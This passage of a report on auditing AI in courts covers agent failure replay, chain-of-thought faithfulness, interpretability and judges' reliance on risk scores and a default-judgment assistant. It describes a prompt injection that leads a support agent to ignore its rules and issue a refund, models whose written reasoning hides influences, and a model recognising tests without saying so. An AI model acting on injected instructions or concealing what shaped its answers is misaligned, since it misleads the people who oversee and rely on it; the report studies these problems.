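When an assistant works in several steps, it can also be unclear which step to fix. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. In the log, the step that paid out the money looks like the one to fix, but it only carried out a decision the agent had already made.

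Shah's method restores exactly what the agent had at a given step, including its instructions, its tools and all earlier messages. With nothing else changed, the model generates that step again, and the agent continues to the end. The expert repeats this many times for each step and counts how often the wrongful refund still happens.

The count can mislead because an agent that repeats the harmless order lookup also gets a new chance at the decision that follows, which makes the lookup seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a measurable difference. In the refund example, that step is the decision, because new choices after it no longer prevent the payment.

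Suppose a legal assistant writes a wrong memo only if its search returns an outdated rule and its drafting step also fails to flag the date. Both mistakes happened in the original run, and each step goes wrong 30 percent of the time when rerun. Rerunning only the search lowers the chance of a wrong memo from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7, and rerunning only the drafting has the same effect. Rerunning both lowers the chance to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91, which is less than the 1.4 obtained by adding the two separate effects.

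The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total fairly by averaging over the order in which the expert repeats the steps. The search contributes 0.7 if it comes first and 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it comes second:

(0.7 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455

The drafting step gets the same share, and the two shares add up to 0.91. When Shah simulated a failure with this total, the program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third step that had no influence.

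Mahale addresses the problem of the harmless lookup differently, by reusing the original random draws for all later steps. In a simulated chain of four steps, an irrelevant step and the decisive one had exactly the same measured effect when the later steps used new random draws. When they reused the original draws, the irrelevant step's effect was exactly zero.

A zero does not clear a step, however. In Mahale's chain, a retrieval step produces a value a, which is 0 or 1, and a later step produces b. The outcome is

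y = 0.5a + 0.5b.

In nine runs out of ten, b copies a, so changing a from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 1. In the tenth, b is the opposite of a, so the same change moves b from 1 to 0 and y stays at 0.5. The retrieval influenced the outcome by two routes that cancelled out, and an expert who saw only that y did not change would wrongly conclude that the retrieval had done nothing.

The two methods named different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs. Shah's rule picked the step that carried out the action, and Mahale's measure picked the retrieval that supplied the information. Mahale does not treat the disagreement as an error, because one method finds where the outcome became inevitable and the other finds whose own choice made the difference. Each party to a dispute could truthfully present the result that suits it, so before the replay the court should settle which question the expert has to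 answer.

Mahale also lists what a record must contain for an expert to run such tests: the steps, the rule that produced the outcome, the random draws in a form that depends only on the run, the step and the repetition number, and the state of any outside database when a tool read it. Each tool must also carry a label showing whether its actions can be undone, so that a replay never, for example, pays a refund a second time. The method for drawing random numbers requires nothing extra if the developer builds it in from the start, but nobody can add it to a run that has already happened.

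Both papers tested their methods only on simulated models whose true causes were known in advance. Mahale planned an experiment to test whether ordinary logs show which steps really mattered, but had no live system to run it on.

### Replays of real agents

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested real models in a simulated back office for an online shop. They collected 62 runs in which small models had failed at tasks such as refunds and product recalls. Each of 13 stronger models then read the whole failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The software restored the shop to its state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent finish, five times over. As a placebo, it did the same with the agent's original action:

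causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Scores ranged from 32.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. With only 62 runs, Canale and Soulis could not establish that any one model was better than another. As a placebo, they replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, and 27.7 percent of the reruns succeeded even though nothing had been corrected. Without the placebo, they would have credited those successes to the proposed correction.

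In one run, an agent calculated compensation for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email, and the task then succeeded in four or five of five reruns, compared with one using the original email. Three models went back nine steps and made the agent look up an order. The task then succeeded in one to three reruns, compared with none using the original action. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund, and all five reruns failed, although three had succeeded with the original amount.

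Two different corrections could therefore repair the same run, so a successful repair does not show that the corrected step was the only cause or the earliest one. The failed correction shows that a plausible diagnosis can be wrong. Agreement among models is not a reliable guide to the cause either. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most of the other models in 87 percent of cases, more often than any other, but ranked eighth at repairing the failures.

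These scores depend on a program that checks every refund to the cent. A court can check a date or a sum this way, but it has no program to check whether a judgment is right. In court, counterfactual replay works best for narrow questions, such as whether changing the account statement changes the memo's conclusion.

### The model's own account

It is much cheaper to read the model's own reasons. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Researchers test its faithfulness with a simple counterfactual replay. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and select the cases in which the answer changes to match the hint. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions it:

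faithfulness rate = cases that acknowledge the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises an early study by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features shifted the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them. Young also describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of models that had learned to reason at length. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so detail is not a sign of faithfulness.

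Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended more on the type of training than on model size.

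How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When it was the user's own opinion, which is the hint a court assistant is most likely to get, they acknowledged it in only 53.9 percent of cases. A judge who writes "I am inclined to dismiss this, please summarise the arguments" may receive a memo that supports dismissal and cites only the statute, without mentioning the judge's view.

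*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts contained words related to the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. Someone who reads only the answer would miss many of these mentions, and some vendors do not show the reasoning text at all. A court that wants evidence of what influenced a memo should therefore require the vendor to keep the reasoning text with the raw output.

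These percentages are approximate. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Each question was also run only once with each hint, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. A model can't acknowledge an influence that did not exist, so counting those cases as unfaithful would make the models look less faithful than they are.

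*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A text may also mention a hint only in a final check, after the model has settled on an answer, so a keyword search can wrongly classify reasoning as either faithful or unfaithful. The objection has some merit, because every explanation leaves something out. But a party who wants to contest a memo needs to know about an influence that changed its conclusion, even if every reason the memo gives is true.

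A more direct test is to change the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also summarises, cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. An answer that stayed the same did not depend on the text they had altered. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

Rule-based software avoids the problem. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether police may share data under EU rules. It applies formal rules to a description of the situation and returns its conclusion with the legal source of each rule that led to it. If the rules don't settle the matter, it prompts the user for the missing facts. In the debt case, such a program could have prompted the user to enter whether the borrower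 had made a part payment. As with the risk score's points table, the explanation is faithful, but the conclusion can still be wrong if the encoded rules or the entered facts are wrong. A language model can also cite a statute, which helps a reviewer check the memo, but the citation does not show that the statute determined the answer.

### Reading the model's internal activity

If the written reasons are incomplete, an investigator could look at the model's calculations. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information from one stage to the next. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent.

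In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that translates activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone:

activation → written description → rebuilt activation

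Training gives a greater reward when the rebuilt numbers are closer to the original, so a description that omits too much scores badly. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, so a description could contain false details and still be good enough to rebuild the numbers. The researchers used the method when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found signs that the model had recognised some situations as tests without mentioning it in its text, and confirmed the findings with other methods.

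A similar reading of the debt memo might show that the activations represented the clerk's apparent preference for dismissal. This would be only a lead, because a model can represent information that doesn't affect its answer. The expert would still have to change the wording and rerun the assistant. Only the vendor, or someone with a copy of the model's file, can take such a reading.

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they will eventually be able to explain. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated from a preliminary audit that about 90 percent of the units examined in the model Qwen3-32B had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but does not think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved. Even if the estimate is right, a list of what each unit does would not yet show how thousands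 of them together produced one memo.

Two leading laboratories have turned away from seeking a complete account of how their models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change, explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). One reason is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest models' written reasoning may therefore be less faithful than the rates measured on older models suggest. Lindsey's team already uses tools that translate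 activations into text for monitoring, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A court should be at least as cautious about accepting these translations as evidence.

### Judges cannot be replayed either

Nobody can rerun a hearing with the judge's state of mind restored and one document changed. People are also poor at identifying the reasons for their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. The shoppers credited the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that the position had affected them. Much the same happens when a model's output follows a hint but its explanation cites something else. It therefore seems unfair to demand that software identify the causes of its output when judges cannot do this for their own decisions.

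This is correct about causes, and software is easier to test than a judge. An expert can change the borrower's name in a file and run the assistant 100 times to see whether the name affects the output. The expert can't repeat this test on a judge, who would remember the file from the first reading.

But the law requires judges to give reasons for their decisions, not to report what caused them. In Europe, this duty is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A court must address the arguments that could decide the case, though not every point the parties raise. By stating a ground in public, the judge commits to it. If the judge dismisses the debt claim on the ground that six years passed without a part payment, the lender can use the corrected statement in the file to show the appeal judges that this is false, even if they don't know what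 the judge was really thinking.

The duty to give reasons can also affect the decision before anyone reads it. A judge who can't write down a defensible ground for the result that first seemed right has to reconsider it. Once the judgment is public, lawyers in later cases can ask why the same ground should not apply to their clients.

This answers only part of the objection. A judge who dislikes a party and has a lawful ground available can give that ground without mentioning the dislike. An appeal court can test whether the stated ground is good, but usually not whether it was the real one. Lawyers disagree about whether judges should have to disclose their actual motives. Other safeguards, such as the rules on bias and conflicts of interest, have to deal with some of these cases.

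A model's explanation does not have the authority of a judge's reasons, because the model is not responsible for the reasons it gives and another run may produce different ones. Until a judge adopts the explanation, it is useful only as a set of claims that a person can check.

### When the judge adopts the machine's reasons

Suppose the judge in the debt case reads the assistant's memo, agrees with it and copies its reasons into the order. The judge is publicly committed to those reasons, and the lender can challenge them on appeal like any others. If the duty to state reasons required only that a judgment contain adequate grounds, it would not matter who wrote them.

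Courts have faced a version of this problem before, when judges copied from the parties. In Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital (2013), the trial judge had taken 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs largely from the plaintiffs' submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone was not enough to overturn the judgment. The law presumes that a judge has done the job properly, so a challenger must show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not considered the issues independently.

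Extending this presumption to text from a language model would be risky. The other side has seen the plaintiffs' submissions and could answer them, but possibly nobody outside the judge's chambers has seen the memo. The presumption also depends on the judge having done some of the work of justifying the result. A language model can write fluent reasons for either result, and on a close question a rounding difference may decide which result its reasons support. A judge who receives finished reasons doesn't face the difficulty of writing them, which might have exposed a weak result.

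The duty to state reasons is therefore a good answer when a judge reached the result, used the tool to help with the wording and can defend every ground from the file. If the judge took both the result and the grounds from the tool, the duty is a poor answer, because the person the law authorises to decide may not have decided anything, even though an appeal can still correct a visible error. Justice Sheehan gave a similar reason for annulling the Quebec arbitration award.

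A judge can show the difference by writing down the intended result and the main reason for it before asking for a draft, much as a provisional sentence would have helped in Loomis. The judge can also ask the assistant to write the best reasons for the opposite result from the same file. If those reasons are about as convincing as the first draft's, the quality of that draft was no reason to prefer its conclusion, and the judge must return to the evidence to choose.

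## Can a judge's review catch the system's errors?

A judge who reviews a system's output can fail in two opposite ways. The judge may follow a wrong output when they would have decided correctly alone, which is how automation bias causes harm. The judge may also ignore a correct output when they would have decided wrongly alone. A general warning against the first failure, such as Wisconsin's notice on COMPAS reports, can encourage the second.

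How often a judge agrees with a system is weak evidence of either failure. A judge who accepts 95 percent of its outputs may be carefully checking a system that is right 95 percent of the time. To detect automation bias, a researcher has to know what the judge would have decided without the output.

### What judges do with risk scores

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Staff calculated the scores for every arrested person. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge (in Dane County, a court commissioner) a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation. The recommendation was either a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, or cash bail. In the other cases, the judge decided without the printout.

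*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first twelve months. The judge ordered a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout and, by coincidence, in 705 of the 948 with it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared these decisions with the recommendations. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases with the printout and in 69.9 percent of cases in which the judge never saw the recommendation. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the high match rate does not by itself show that the judge was rubber-stamping the recommendations.

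It is harder to find out whether the decisions improved. A judge makes a mistake by releasing someone who then misses a hearing, or by demanding cash from someone who would have come anyway. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, but it follows from a subtraction:

cash bail for people who would have appeared = all who would have appeared − those released who did appear

Because the trial split cases at random, the share of people who would have appeared if released should be the same in both halves, so it cancels out when the halves are compared. In the data from Imai and colleagues, 23.12 percent of people were released and missed a hearing without the printout, compared with 23.31 percent with it. Another 51.64 percent were released and appeared without the printout, compared with 51.05 percent with it. The judge therefore made about 0.19 + 0.59 = 0.78 more mistakes per 100 cases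 with the printout, a difference well within what chance could produce.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for new arrests or violent arrests either. They also estimated that always following the recommendation would have produced more mistakes than the judge made on missed hearings and violent arrests, mainly by requiring cash bail unnecessarily. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge. In this county, then, many of the judge's departures from the recommendation were sound.

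The final results differ slightly from the early ones. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that over the whole trial the printout did move decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 58 percent received a signature bond without the printout and 45 percent with it. Yet rates of new arrests were almost identical (27 percent without it and 28 percent with it), and missed hearings and days in jail did not change significantly.

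Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the scores distinguished poorly between risky and safe people in Dane County, and bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. If the second is right, even a perfect review of every score would hardly have changed the results. The trial is good evidence that showing judges this score did not help, but weak evidence on whether they noticed wrong scores.

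A score may matter most when the judge is undecided. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash. The presiding official called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, following the assessment. If someone had miscounted his missed hearings, the mistake could have decided the outcome.

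### When judges override the score

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the study, they reported that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Virginia did not assign the scores at random, so the study is weaker evidence about cause and effect than the Dane County trial.

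The Virginia judges departed from the recommendations in consistent ways. They were more lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rates as likely to reoffend but whom courts have long considered less blameworthy. This is a disagreement about the purpose of a sentence, so a reviewer should not count it as a failure to understand the score. But judges also departed towards longer sentences for Black defendants, which may reflect bias. An override rate combines both kinds of departure, so a court needs the judges' reasons to tell them apart.

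Judges also differ greatly in how closely they follow a score, as a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found in Virginia and Kentucky. Some are much better at overriding than others. A 2022 draft of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, estimated that 90 percent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random ones. In the published version, which covers 62 judges, the better judges were much less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address predicted little.

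The bail judges in that study would mostly have done better to follow the algorithm, while the Dane County judge did better than the recommendation. Whether judges should defer more therefore depends on the particular tool and judge.

### A recommendation can change decisions without new information

Kentucky has given bail judges a risk score for decades. In the spring of 2011, a court officer would telephone the judge, describe the case and perhaps mention whether the score was low, moderate or high. That June, a new law kept the same formula but recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score.

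*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) measures the effect of this recommendation using about 131,000 bail decisions. Before the law, judges released about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of the increase may come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright therefore compared defendants on either side of the boundary between a score of 13 (moderate) and 14 (high). Before the law, those just below the boundary were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. This 6.2-point increase is about 40 percent of the 16 percent release rate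 at a score of 14. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases, and concludes that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for people near the boundary.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, who can point to the legislature's advice if a released person commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, fits this account. It reports that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after. Defendants' behavior changed little.

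The Kentucky judges could not easily have caught a wrong score, because they heard only the risk level. In the points table in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a defendant with a pending case (7 points), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2), an earlier missed hearing (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) had 13 points. If the officer failed to verify the defendant's income, that added 1 point. The judge would then hear "high" instead of "moderate", and the recommendation to release would disappear. The judge could not tell from the risk level that the result depended on that one point.

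The most direct evidence that judges can miss errors comes from sentencing guidelines, a simpler tool that recommends a sentence from facts about the crime and the offender. Albright cites a 2012 study in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that people had miscalculated some of the recommendations. These mistakes affected the sentences, so review by a judge did not reliably stop them, even though the recommendations were only advice.

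In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on risk scores and reach more reassuring conclusions. They find that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that judges often override them and show no sign of over-reliance. They also see the declining use of scores in Virginia as a reason to worry less about automation bias.

Their conclusion about average effects is well supported, but it does not rule out automation bias in the cases that matter most. A judge may override hundreds of recommendations on policy grounds and still accept one that rests on a miscounted hearing. The field studies of risk scores compared decisions made with and without a tool, but did not insert known errors to see whether a judge would find them.

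### Language models are harder to check

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out research tools, summaries and drafting software, and their findings may not apply to these tools. A bail judge has a police affidavit, hears both lawyers and can form an opinion without the score. But a judge who asks a language model to summarise a 300-page file usually wants to avoid reading all of it, and so may have no independent view to compare with the summary.

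A judge who sees only one output also cannot tell how much the system's answers vary. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models the same invented employment case ten times each. Awards from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The experiment measured the problem a reviewer would face, but no judges took part, so it did not test how well they would handle it. The models are also now old.

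Trials with law students suggest that the form of the software's output affects how much it helps. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues summarise several of these trials in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). In one with 206 students, software that highlighted passages in legal complaints cut working time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In another, 59 students worked much faster on drafting tasks with GPT-4, but the quality changed little. Worledge and colleagues then tested a tool that does part of a court's own review.

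### The Los Angeles Default Assistant

If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment without a trial. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases. When they don't, the court's review is the only check on the claim, because there is no opponent to point out mistakes. Staff receive up to 30,000 requests a year and have an average of about four minutes for each file of about 55 pages.

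Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders. Law students trained by a lawyer checked each file, and the team used the majority answer of three independent readers. They found major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late, in 4 percent of the cases. In 10 percent, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount awarded. In 32 percent, the plaintiff should have had to correct the papers before judgment.

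The team worked with the court's judges and attorneys to turn the legal rules into seven requirements, each divided into smaller questions. A case meets a requirement only if the answer to every question under it is satisfactory. They then built the Default Assistant, which uses the language model GPT-4.1 to check each question in three steps:

1. It searches the file for the most relevant pages and asks the model to extract passages and tables that bear on the question.
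2. Ordinary software looks for each passage in the original document, replaces it with the exact text and discards any it can't find.
3. The model receives only the passages that survived and writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with a short explanation. Each citation opens the original page with the passage highlighted.

This order prevents the model from citing an invented quotation, the fault that forced two US judges to withdraw rulings in 2025. The search can still miss a page, and the model can still misunderstand a real passage.

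To test the assistant, the team recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes. They assigned the students at random to work with or without it. Both groups had the same checklist, the same files and up to ten minutes per case. Only one group saw the recommendations and citations. The comparison covers 204 case reviews in each group, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Requirement | What the file must contain | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
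|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | Proof of the last payment date, and a claim filed within four years of it | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Charge-off balance | Proof of the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 95 | 94 |
| Debtor's address | Proof of the last address the lender had | 85 | 92 | 89 |
| Chain of title | Proof of each sale of the debt | 88 | 93 | 92 |
| Agreement to the debt | A contract, or a statement showing that the debtor used the account | 95 | 98 | 96 |
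| Sworn declaration | A signed statement by someone who knows the records | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Consistent request | A request for no more than the original complaint sought | 90 | 91 | 93 |

With the assistant, students' average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to 94 percent (6.0 percent in relative terms), which eliminated almost half of the wrong answers. The students also spent 25.9 percent less time on each requirement, or about 13 seconds. Accuracy improved most clearly for the payment date, the balance and the address, which a reviewer has to search many pages to find but can check quickly once somebody has found them.

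Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Students without the assistant wrongly rejected 18 percent of claims that had no major defect, compared with 9 percent for students with it. There is much less evidence on catching the worst defects. Of 11 reviews in which such a defect should have prevented judgment, students alone rejected the claim in 8 and students with the assistant in 9. The difference was larger in the 18 reviews where the plaintiff had requested too much money. Students alone noticed this in 11, and students with the assistant in 17.

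### Did the students catch the assistant's mistakes?

Worledge and colleagues also examined cases where the assistant was wrong. They counted a case as over-reliance when a student with the assistant accepted its wrong recommendation and a student without it answered correctly. This happened in a few cases for each requirement, but students still caught most of the assistant's mistakes. A weakness of this count is that it compares different students, and the one who worked alone may simply have been more careful.

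The team also counted cases of appropriate reliance, in which the assistant was right, the assisted student agreed with it, and the unassisted student was wrong. These cases outnumbered the losses from over-reliance, so assistance improved accuracy overall.

The students also rejected some correct recommendations, and the accuracy figures give a rough estimate of how many. The 204 reviews, each covering seven requirements, produced 1,428 answers. About 104 of these would have been wrong if the students had accepted every recommendation, and about 90 actually were. Since the students corrected more than half of the assistant's mistakes, they must also have rejected a few dozen correct recommendations. Human review therefore improved on the assistant's accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, and the team did not find this difference statistically significant.

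The court still needs reviewers, because nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong, and the law may require a person to decide. But the result suggests that the court would gain more from helping reviewers recognise correct recommendations than from urging them to be sceptical.

### What students cannot show about court staff

Court attorneys have often reviewed hundreds of these files and know the common defects, so the assistant may help them less. They also have less time. Based on the published averages, students with the assistant needed about four and a quarter minutes for the seven requirements, slightly more than the four minutes staff have. A reviewer this short of time might read only the word "satisfied" and not open the citation.

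The students were also stricter than the court. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none under the requirements the team checked, although six had major defects. An assistant might help the court more than it helped the students, because the court misses more defects, or staff who are used to granting requests might dismiss its warnings. We can't tell from the trial which is more likely.

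Four hours is also too short to show what happens after months of use. Reviewers may stop checking the assistant after seeing it give a thousand correct answers, or stop using it because they remember two bad mistakes. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court that could measure both effects. It could also show whether judges act on the defects that staff report, a step the student trial left out.

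### Which parts of a structured review help?

A structured review checks an output against a fixed list of requirements, with the evidence in view, and records each finding. The evidence that such a list helps is encouraging but indirect. Both groups of students in Los Angeles used the checklist, so the trial could not measure its effect. Students working alone with it rejected most claims with major defects, while the court had rejected none of the six in its sample. But the students also had more time and recent training. Worledge and colleagues think the list may have helped, and cite research on surgical checklists.

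A checklist works best where the law sets out what a plaintiff must prove. It is much less useful for deciding whether a witness is honest. It can also be out of date by the time the judge signs. In the invented debt case, a clerk following a checklist would have consulted an account statement that the lender later corrected. The software should therefore reopen an item whenever any of its supporting documents changes.

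The evidence for keeping the sources visible is better. In earlier research that Worledge and colleagues cite, people relied more on wrong recommendations when the system added a free-form explanation, and less when they could check the answer against evidence. The trial of highlighted complaints also supports keeping the sources visible. The Los Angeles trial supports recommendations and citations together, but no group saw recommendations without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed.

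Citations also direct the reviewer to what the assistant found, and a page it missed has no citation. When the question is whether something exists, such as a part payment, the screen should therefore also list the documents the assistant did not use, so that the reviewer can open them.

How useful a recorded reason is depends on the rule that requires it. In Kentucky, a judge could override the recommendation by saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone. Giving this reason took almost no effort, and only judges who overrode the recommendation had to give one. If accepting an output requires no reason, a busy reviewer has an incentive to accept it. A court should require a reason whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the output, and the reason should identify something in the file, such as the page that shows the last payment.

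Specific reasons would also help the court improve its reviews later. If judges in the bail study had recorded that they detained people because of out-of-state addresses, the court could have checked this reason against what happened to similar people who were released, then told the judges that the address was a poor guide. This does not show that writing a reason improves the original decision. The Kentucky study measured the effect of a recommendation, not the effect of requiring judges to explain an override.

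The two US judges who withdrew rulings now use second readers in their chambers. Whether a second reader helps depends on how independent that reader is of the first. If each reader misses 20 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). If both start from the same misleading summary, they may miss the same errors, and the figure could stay close to 20 percent. The second reader should therefore work from the file without seeing the first reader's conclusion or the assistant's.

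In the Los Angeles audit, even careful readers with detailed instructions and an average of 14 minutes per case disagreed on the payment date and time limit about 12 percent of the time. The team needed a third reader to settle the answers. A court with four minutes per case can't do this for every file, but it could for large claims or for cases in which the reviewer and the assistant disagree.

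Sampling past decisions takes much less work. A court can pick closed cases at random, have someone review them thoroughly and compare the results with the original decisions. The Los Angeles audit did this and found defects that the court's routine review had missed. A sample of 188 gives only a rough estimate, since a measured rate of 4 percent could mean a true rate of about 2 to 8 percent. But even 2 percent of 30,000 requests a year would be 600 cases.

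The sample has to include outputs that reviewers accepted, because a reviewer who misses an error through automation bias leaves no override to look for. The court could also put a few old files with known errors among the reviewers' training cases and count how many of the errors the reviewers find. This would directly measure how well reviewers catch errors, which the field studies of risk scores could not do. Sampling is less useful for bail decisions, because even a thorough reader can't tell whether a person who stayed in jail would have come back for the hearing.

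### Judging first and asking the machine afterwards

A judge who records a provisional view before seeing the system's output creates evidence of how the output affected the decision, which was missing in Loomis. Over many cases, these records would also show how often judges abandoned a correct view for a wrong output, and how often they kept a wrong view despite a correct output.

It is less clear that recording a view first makes judges' decisions better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which judges showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A judge who has written down an answer may defend it against sound advice. Neither the Dane County trial nor the Los Angeles trial included a group that had to record a view first, so they can't show whether the gain in independence outweighs this risk.

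In *The Order of Work*, Scott Schlegel, a judge on Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, proposes building the order of steps into the court's software. The software first checks each filing for deadlines, page limits and other formal rules, and links every citation to the case or exhibit it refers to. It then stops, and no generative AI becomes available until a law clerk or staff attorney has read the parties' arguments and certified completing an initial analysis.

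After this certification, the AI tools can produce timelines, summaries and a neutral memo that sets out the facts and arguments without a conclusion. The judge, who has also reviewed the record, discusses the case with the clerk, sets a preliminary direction and decides whether to use AI for drafting. The drafting tools unlock only after these steps. Before the court issues the decision, another tool compares the draft with the court's earlier opinions and flags possible conflicts. The judge can then follow, distinguish or overrule those opinions.

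The proposal is part of a wider framework. Butler reports in *Augmenting justice* that Schlegel thinks each decision needs the right person at the right point, not just a human somewhere in the process. The framework also requires staff to check facts and citations before an output can influence an order. Schlegel recommends starting with limited matters and thinks current tools aren't ready for complex appeals or long records.

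The pause would have prevented the use of AI before anyone had read the file. But if certifying an analysis takes only a click, a tired clerk can do it without having done the work. The software should instead require the clerk to write a sentence giving the provisional answer and the page that supports it. Someone should also check the "neutral" memo, because a summary with no conclusion can still favour one side by leaving out a document. The workflow has no second independent reader and no later sampling, so the court would still need another way to find mistakes that everyone involved had missed.

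Schlegel proposes a design but reports no test results. A court could test the pause with the method Dane County used for its risk score, turning the pause on only for even-numbered cases. Independent readers who didn't know which cases had the pause would check a sample from each half against the file. If the reviewers who had to commit themselves first caught more of the assistant's errors without rejecting more of its correct answers, the pause would be worth the extra minutes.

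## What do courts and legislators now require?

A court can choose to keep decision records and run structured reviews, but a losing party can insist on them only if a rule requires them. The hypothetical debt case provides a test for such rules. The lender lost because the assistant used an account statement that omitted a part payment and because the clerk deleted the assistant's warning. To retrace this, the lender or an appeal court would need to know that the assistant's memo existed, obtain its inputs and raw output, and see what the clerk and the judge did with it. A rule passes the test if a court following it would still have this material at the time of the appeal and would have to show it to someone who could use it there.

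### Which court software the EU's AI Act covers

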